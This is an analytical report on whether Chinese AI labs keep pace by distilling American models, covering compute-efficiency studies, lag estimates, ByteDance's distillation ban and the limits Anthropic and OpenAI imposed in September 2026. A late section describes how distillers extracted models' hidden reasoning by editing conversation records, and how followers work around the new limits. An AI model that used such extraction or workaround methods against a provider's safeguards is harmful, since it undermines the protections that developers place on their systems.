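The most detailed breakdown by developer comes from three researchers at MIT, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Most of the models came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The team calculated each model's training compute as:

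compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

They then fitted a regression, which finds the numbers that make a formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising even though the score cannot exceed 100%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to about 49%.

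The period effect is the same for every model from the same period, so it represents progress shared across the field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is what one company's models have in common after the formula accounts for compute and date. The model effect is whatever remains.

Each effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

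The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

### How much compute explains

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in score. Developer effects explain 14 to 18% in the main estimates, and shared progress explains less than either. Almost half of the variation remains in the model effects.

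Even models from the same developer vary widely in efficiency. After the formula accounts for compute and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. That gap is several times the efficiency gain shared across the field.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the top models' performance to compute. They compare the best model in their data from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

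| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

By this estimate, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

The estimates of developer effects are too uncertain to show whether frontier labs have better methods than followers. Compared with small developers, Nvidia and Microsoft both appear about 61 times as efficient, 01.AI 23 times, OpenAI 10 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But the uncertainty range for OpenAI runs from below 1 to more than 500 times.

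### What a shared gain does for a lab with less compute

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and neither amount changes. If the leader scores 50% in the first period, the MIT formula gives these results:

| | Compute | Equivalent after the 7.5-fold gain | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 750 | 50% | 67% |
| Follower | 10 | 75 | 31% | 48% |

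The follower almost reaches the leader's old score, but the leader is still 19 points ahead. A shared gain multiplies both amounts of compute by the same number, so the ratio stays at ten. To close the gap, the follower needs a gain that the leader does not get, which training on the leader's outputs could provide.

A shared method may help the larger lab more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in very small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If a new method cut compute needs by a factor of 15 for the leader and 7.5 for the follower, the follower's tenfold disadvantage in compute would in effect become twentyfold. The experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run, so it is uncertain how strong this effect is at the frontier.

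The 7.5 estimate is also fragile. When Mertens and colleagues run the regression on major developers only, their coefficients imply a shared gain of about 2, but about 50 for the larger half of those developers' models. In the main regression, the whole gain also comes before July 2024, with none in the last nine months of the data.

### Errors in the compute figures

OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4.5's training compute. The MIT team uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 5,000 times as many as for Llama 2 70B. This is probably much too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶, a figure one online commenter gives, the formula would still attribute about 1.9 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, or three-quarters, to compute.

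The study also overstates how far the frontier moved because it starts with Llama 2, which was already below the frontier when Meta released it. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months earlier.

Mertens and colleagues repeat their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that compute remains the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. They estimate that its training took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what their formula gives when applied to all 671 billion of its parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times fewer.

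With this error corrected, the extra compute explains only about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, or roughly a quarter. The calculation is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the 0.79. But it suggests that OpenAI reached its score mainly through compute, while most of DeepSeek's improvement over Llama 2 came from other sources, which could include its own methods, published research, better data and other models' outputs. The error also helps explain why DeepSeek, which is known for efficient training, has the lowest efficiency of the ten major developers in the study.

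### Limits of the test and the dates

MMLU-Pro does not test agents, and developers can train towards it, as with any public test. The results also depend on the subject. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain is 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold, and the spread between models of the same developer is 186-fold rather than 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. A developer could do that with its own problems or with worked solutions from a stronger model.

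The study leaves out o1 and nine other reasoning models because the data do not include the compute these models use while answering. When the team adds them, compute explains less of frontier progress but remains the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, but the heavy use of Claude that Anthropic describes took place in 2026. The study therefore provides little evidence about the period when the dispute over copying has been most intense.

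### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

A follower can keep up by reaching levels that others have already reached, without advancing the frontier. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distinguishes this catch-up progress from progress at the frontier in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

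Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability after the first model has reached it. If the first model took 100 units of compute and a year later another lab matched it with 5, catch-up progress was 20-fold that year. Frontier progress is the increase in the best attainable capability for a given amount of compute as methods improve. It is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how well the old methods would have worked with far more compute.

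Scher says catch-up might be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on an existing model's outputs, know that the result is possible and may learn how the first lab achieved it. But better methods could be especially valuable at the frontier, where adding compute might achieve little because of diminishing returns.

Scher estimated catch-up using a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's index. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then measured how quickly the required compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

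Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take a more indirect approach. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assume that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model improves with compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. They estimate k from the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of:

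e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. With the Llama 2 family alone the factor is 4, and with Llama 3.1 alone it is 20. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate a rate of about 3.5 a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using the length of tasks models can complete. The table converts these rates into the time until a lab with a tenth of the original compute could reach the same level.

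| Source | Fall in required compute per year | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues (7.5-fold over about 20 months) | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 7 months |

The studies use different tests, dates and models, so the difference between Scher's 16 and the lower figures is not a reliable measure of the advantage of following. When Ho and colleagues track the cheapest model at each level, much as Scher does, their median is 10, and individual results run from 2 to 400.

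Scher's results vary even more, from about 2-fold a year at one score level to 30,000-fold at another. The second figure is so high partly because xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the data to reach that level, used much more compute than necessary. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and methods did not improve that much in a week.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the results depended on wasteful models of this kind. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Shah then withdrew that criticism. He still thinks Scher's rates are too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, but he agrees that an older estimate of 3-fold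 a year is too low for catch-up.

### Why distillation looks like efficiency

All these studies compare a model's score with the compute used to train it. When a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, they do not count the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that distillation therefore appears as a large gain in efficiency. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

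Suppose two followers each match a frontier model with a tenth of its compute, one by filtering its data better and the other by training on the frontier model's answers. If they release their models on the same day, their compute, scores and release dates are identical, so a regression on these variables will estimate a tenfold efficiency gain for both.

In the MIT regression, a lab's gain from distillation can appear in any of three terms. If the lab uses distillation for all its models, the gain raises its developer effect. If it does so for only one model, the gain appears in that model's effect. If most labs start distilling at about the same time, the gain counts as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues give teacher models as an example of what a developer effect may contain.

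The way they count training data makes this more likely. Most of the 809 models are versions of a much smaller number of base models. A version usually gets its base model's token count, so its compute estimate leaves out any later training on a teacher's answers. Counting those tokens would barely change the estimate, because distillation uses far fewer tokens than pre-training.

One of the study's main examples of growing efficiency is a distilled model. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the smaller network to match it on 94 billion tokens. The 2.5 × 10²¹ figure covers only the training of the smaller network. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which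 took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Including that training, Minitron needed more compute than Flan-UL2.

Nvidia distilled its own model, but the calculation would be the same if the teacher belonged to a rival. Microsoft, the other developer with a factor of about 61, trained its Phi models largely on synthetic data, some of it written by OpenAI's models. Both of the companies that look most efficient in the study therefore relied on teacher models.

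Scher's analysis has the same feature. To check his results, he compares two Alibaba models released about seven months apart. The newer one scored higher with a tenth of the compute, and according to Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report, it learned partly from larger Qwen3 models.

### Attempts to take distillation out

Ho and colleagues exclude known distilled models when they calculate their sixfold rate. With those models included, the rate is about fivefold. This comparison is too weak to show that distillation hardly matters. Labs often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models probably remain in the sixfold calculation. Even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. The fivefold calculation also adds a fourth model family to the estimate of k, so distillation is not the only difference between the two. And because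 the plausible range is 1 to 50, a twofold or threefold contribution from distillation could go undetected.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training models themselves. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this, combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, far below the other estimates.

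The experiment did not test synthetic data, so distillation could account for some of the difference. But the models were tiny by commercial standards, the tests were easy, and there was no post-training, all of which could also have reduced the gain. The text may also have included some copying, since recent web pages contain chatbot answers.

The large contribution from data supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data has mattered far more than new algorithms. This makes the origin of follower labs' data more important. A lab can improve its data by filtering web pages, paying experts to write examples, or having a frontier model write them, and all three look like the same gain in efficiency in a statistical study.

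Scher thinks catch-up estimates should include distilled models, because labs that are catching up will normally use whatever models exist. He notes an exception when a frontier lab cuts off a competitor's access, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's employees. His 16-fold and 60-fold rates come from years in which followers could learn from stronger models, so they may be too high for a follower that has lost access to them.

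## How large the lag would be without copying

By most estimates, Chinese labs would be three to seven months further behind than they are now if they could not train on American models' outputs. That would leave the best Chinese models roughly six to 14 months behind. Nobody has measured this directly, and the more detailed estimates rely on some of the same evidence.

### An estimate from compute

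The most explicit calculation comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts with the 16-fold American advantage in AI compute and, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, expects it to produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

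A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so the 13 months imply that the frontier gains the equivalent of one doubling of compute every 3.25 months. To make up 6.5 months, distillation would have to help a Chinese lab as much as two doublings, or quadrupling its compute.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio, and sources disagree about it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11-fold if the US tightens its chip controls. AI Futures Project cites public reports that suggest only a fourfold difference, but these compare one year's spending on chips, not all the chips each side can use. The table keeps IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling and assumes a current lag of 6.5 months.

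| American compute advantage | Lead expected from compute alone | Months left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6.5 months | 0 |
| 11-fold | 11.2 months | 4.7 |
| 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 |

With a fourfold advantage, the shortage of compute would account for the whole lag.

The 13-month estimate also assumes that Chinese labs get as much out of each unit of compute as American labs do. They can do so partly because they read American papers and learn from American products, so the estimate is of the lag without distillation but with other kinds of borrowing. ChinaTalk gives almost the same figure, 13 to 14 months, for the lag if China could not follow the US at all. It argues that other forms of following also help, such as waiting for RL environments to become cheaper. But a present lag of seven months plus 6.5 months for distillation already comes to 13.5 months,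 which leaves almost nothing for those other forms.

### Epoch's three routes

Epoch AI asks how a lab with a tenth of the compute of frontier labs could keep up with them. It considers three routes: inventing better methods faster than frontier labs do, replicating their methods, and using their models. For each, it asks whether followers gain much more than frontier labs, since a shared gain would not close the gap.

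Only the first route could take a follower past the frontier by itself. Epoch doubts that followers are more inventive than frontier labs, but it allows an exception for a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek may therefore have overcome a tenfold shortage of compute once, on some tests and four months late, but OpenAI had made the breakthrough.

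Replication is not enough either, in Epoch's view, partly because frontier labs borrow from followers too.

Distillation is more one-sided, because a frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch roughly guesses that it gives a several-fold gain, which is less than the follower's tenfold shortage. If the gain is fourfold, as IFP's figures imply, that shortage would act like a 2.5-fold one, and at IFP's rate the follower's lag would fall from about 11 months to just over four.

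Epoch concludes that the three routes together probably give less than a factor of ten. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the gains multiply. A follower that got a factor of five from distillation and two from replication would make up the whole tenfold difference.

Epoch and IFP roughly agree, but both draw on DeepSeek's experiments with small student models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Those experiments date from January 2025, and the value of distillation changes quickly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was new, Interconnects considered it an unusually good teacher of agentic behaviour, but expected its advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

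### Estimates from Khan, DeepSeek and Anthropic

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation. The Economist article that reports this, reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives the current lag as three to six months but does not explain how Khan reached the estimate.

A similar figure comes from inside DeepSeek, a follower lab. SBS News' *우리는 끝났다* (2026) summarises a report by The Information, in which one unnamed source described an internal estimate that the lag, put at three to six months, could grow to nine if American labs blocked distillation completely. DeepSeek's researchers know better than outsiders what their models learned from, but their estimate reached the public third-hand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also gives a longer current lag. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li,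 2026) reports that in July he put China six to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power.

Anthropic gives the largest figure. In May 2026 it wrote that the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls through smuggling and data centres abroad. Anthropic shows no calculation, and it has a commercial interest in both measures.

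| Estimate | Present lag | Lag after the change | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | About 6.5 months | 13 months | No distillation |
| Khan | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | No distillation |
| DeepSeek, internal | 3 to 6 months | 9 months | No distillation |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | No following of any kind |
| Anthropic | At least several months | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | No distillation and much less access to American chips |

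Chips probably account for most of Anthropic's range. At IFP's rate, a 12-month lead corresponds to about 13 times as much compute, which is less than the advantage IFP thinks the US already has. A 24-month lead would require nearly 170 times as much, but Anthropic expects the US advantage to grow. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

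### Why some developers expect a smaller effect

Nathan Lambert has given distillation less weight over time. In February 2026, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that constant distillation probably explained a large part of how open models kept up. A few months later, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he called distillation "not a panacea" and predicted that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

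A developer at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils, makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Labs mostly use distilled data to give a model a start before RL, which produces the large gains. Chinese labs could pay Chinese experts to write the same material, but they prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

Fedasiuk (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions on labs that use fraud to distil but expects them to "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He cites R1's reinforcement learning and Moonshot AI's work on swarms of agents as Chinese advances. Another War on the Rocks article calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between the two countries. It notes that the American lead on one leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, but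 the lead would also have shrunk if Chinese labs had improved by other means.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because distillation can save a lab a lot of money without saving it many months. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest so much in distillation if it did not pay. But it would pay even if it only saved them the cost of hiring experts. In that case, if they lost access to distillation, the lag would grow only until they organised a replacement.

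Kevin Xu expects that to be a temporary setback. He writes in Interconnected that China lacks a full data industry like the one supplying American labs, but that the business is easy to enter and will appear once there is demand. He thinks independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most, while labs inside large companies could use data from the parent's other products. Xu wrote this before Anthropic reported that Alibaba, one of those large companies, had used Claude more than any other lab. Alibaba may still need Claude less than a start-up does, but it evidently found Claude useful despite having its own data.

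Start-ups would also find it harder to afford a replacement for what they copy. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### ByteDance's ban

In July 2026, Zhang Yiming ordered ByteDance to stop distilling any model from outside the company, while its Chinese rivals continued to distill. This is a weaker natural experiment than it seems. AI Under Heaven notes that ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, so the main change in July was that staff could no longer distill open models either. Comparing ByteDance's models before and after the order would therefore reveal little about the value of Claude's or GPT's outputs.

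Comparing ByteDance with its rivals since 2023 might reveal more if employees obeyed the earlier rule, but there is some reason to doubt that they did. LatePost, a Chinese technology outlet, paraphrased Zhang as telling staff that distillation only replicates what Claude can already do. That warning would be odd if the lab had not copied Claude for three years, though he may have meant open models whose developers had trained them on Claude's outputs.

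ByteDance may also have had a political motive for the ban, since The Information reported that Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House. If so, the ban is weaker evidence of what he thinks distillation does to a lab. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind without distillation, which suggests that the ban did hurt the company, but the reports don't give the lag in months. Hindustan Times adds that ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it has other sources of revenue.

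### The limits that began in September

A broader test began in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. In August, somebody had found a way to obtain their models' full reasoning, which is normally hidden, and both companies tried to block it. Anthropic stopped some new API accounts from editing the record of a conversation, which had been one way to extract the reasoning. It also began charging for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts now cost money.

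By October Anthropic said the amount of data distillers harvested from Claude had fallen by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that its own testers recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time before the changes and less than 1% afterwards. Chinese researchers describe a similar drop. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* cites interviews by the Chinese outlet 36Kr in which they said data they once got in one attempt now takes up to ten attempts.

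A 90% cut in data would not necessarily remove 90% of the benefit. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude by February, while DeepSeek trained its small student models on about four billion. After a 90% cut, a lab in MiniMax's position would still get 10 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek used, but after a 99% cut it would get only one billion. Anthropic's figure also covers only the data collection it can detect, so the true reduction may be smaller.

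Followers can also get around the limits. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. In programming, much of what a follower wants is visible, because the customer's own computer makes the edits and runs the tests that Claude requests. SBS News reports that one company gives the same question to its own model and an American model, asks the American model to correct the Chinese model's answer, and repeats the process. CafeF reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are hiring experts in fields such as medicine and law to write training material, much as Xu predicted.

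Three months later, the models show little clear effect. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model was only 64 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, but Moonshot had probably gathered most of the training data before September. Later that month, Tom's Hardware found Kimi well behind Claude Fable 5.2. However, the index it used had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the gap is not comparable with earlier ones. Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed a release, but Reuters attributed the delay to a shortage of chips.

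### What a fair test would need

Chip restrictions are the main complication in judging the effect of the new limits on distillation. On 19 November, about ten weeks after those limits began, an American rule took effect that bars renting advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal for such chips in Indonesia, according to SBS News. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either measure could be the cause.

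A comparison group would help to separate them. Researchers could compare labs that relied on distillation with a lab that did not but faced the same shortage of chips:

effect of losing distillation = change in the distilling labs' lag − change in the other lab's lag

Suppose that by the end of 2027 the distilling labs' lag has grown from six months to ten, and ByteDance's from eight to ten. The distilling labs have fallen another four months behind and ByteDance another two, so the estimated effect of losing distillation is the difference, two months.

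ByteDance is an imperfect comparison. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance trains its main models on American chips in South-East Asia, so the chip rule may affect it unusually strongly. The July ban could also still be slowing it down. Either would make ByteDance's lag grow more, so the estimated effect of losing distillation would be too small.

The test will also probably have to run well into 2027. A training run takes perhaps three months, and a lab can keep using answers it collected before September. The effect should become visible once frontier models have gained skills that those answers don't cover. By then the chip rule will apply in full, because its 90-day grace period for existing data centres ends in February.

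Scores from a single date cannot replace such a test. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. That could be because science and programming are easier to distil, or because Chinese labs spent their limited compute on the most profitable skills.

### If frontier labs slowed down

These estimates matter most in the debate over whether American labs can slow down without being overtaken. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the size of the American lead limits how much American labs can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the American labs slowed by more than that lead. The Economist's article argues that American labs may be able to slow down more than this, since followers that depend on American models would slow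 down too.

Suppose that American labs stopped improving their models while Chinese compute kept growing as before. As a rough estimate from IFP's figures, Chinese labs would catch up in about 6.5 months with distillation and 13 months without it. If they could build on everything they had copied, they would take the lead after 6.5 months, as in the frozen-frontier model. If copied abilities didn't help them advance further, they would catch up at 6.5 months and then stall until month 13. If American labs slowed to half speed instead of stopping, both periods would double, to 13 and 26 months.

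There is good reason to expect followers to build on some of what they copy. CNAS points out that developers can use abilities gained in post-training to improve the next round of pre-training, and that other Chinese labs can then distil the resulting model. Xu argues that the people who build a student model can surpass its teacher even if the student itself does not. Labs such as DeepSeek also already run large-scale RL, so they could shift more compute to it if the supply of new American models slowed. However, some Chinese researchers told The Economist that AI systems able to build their own successors may require infrastructure that labs relying on distillation will not have.

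How labs slow down also matters. If American labs gave up half their compute, they would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months of their lead at IFP's rate. ChinaTalk therefore thinks limits on compute would cost the US part of its lead but probably not all of it.

American labs could instead keep developing at full speed and hold each model back for another six months of safety tests. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap, because Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model. The delay would work only if all the frontier labs adopted it. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Zhipu AI could still use a comparable model from another American company.

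In the example, cutting Chinese labs off before a slowdown would remove the chance that they take the lead after 6.5 months and leave them with 13 months of work. But it would also give them a reason to invest in their own data and RL, which could shorten the 13 months. Xu therefore suggests that a country that wants to keep its competitor behind might do better to tolerate some distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer, by contrast, focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to stop.
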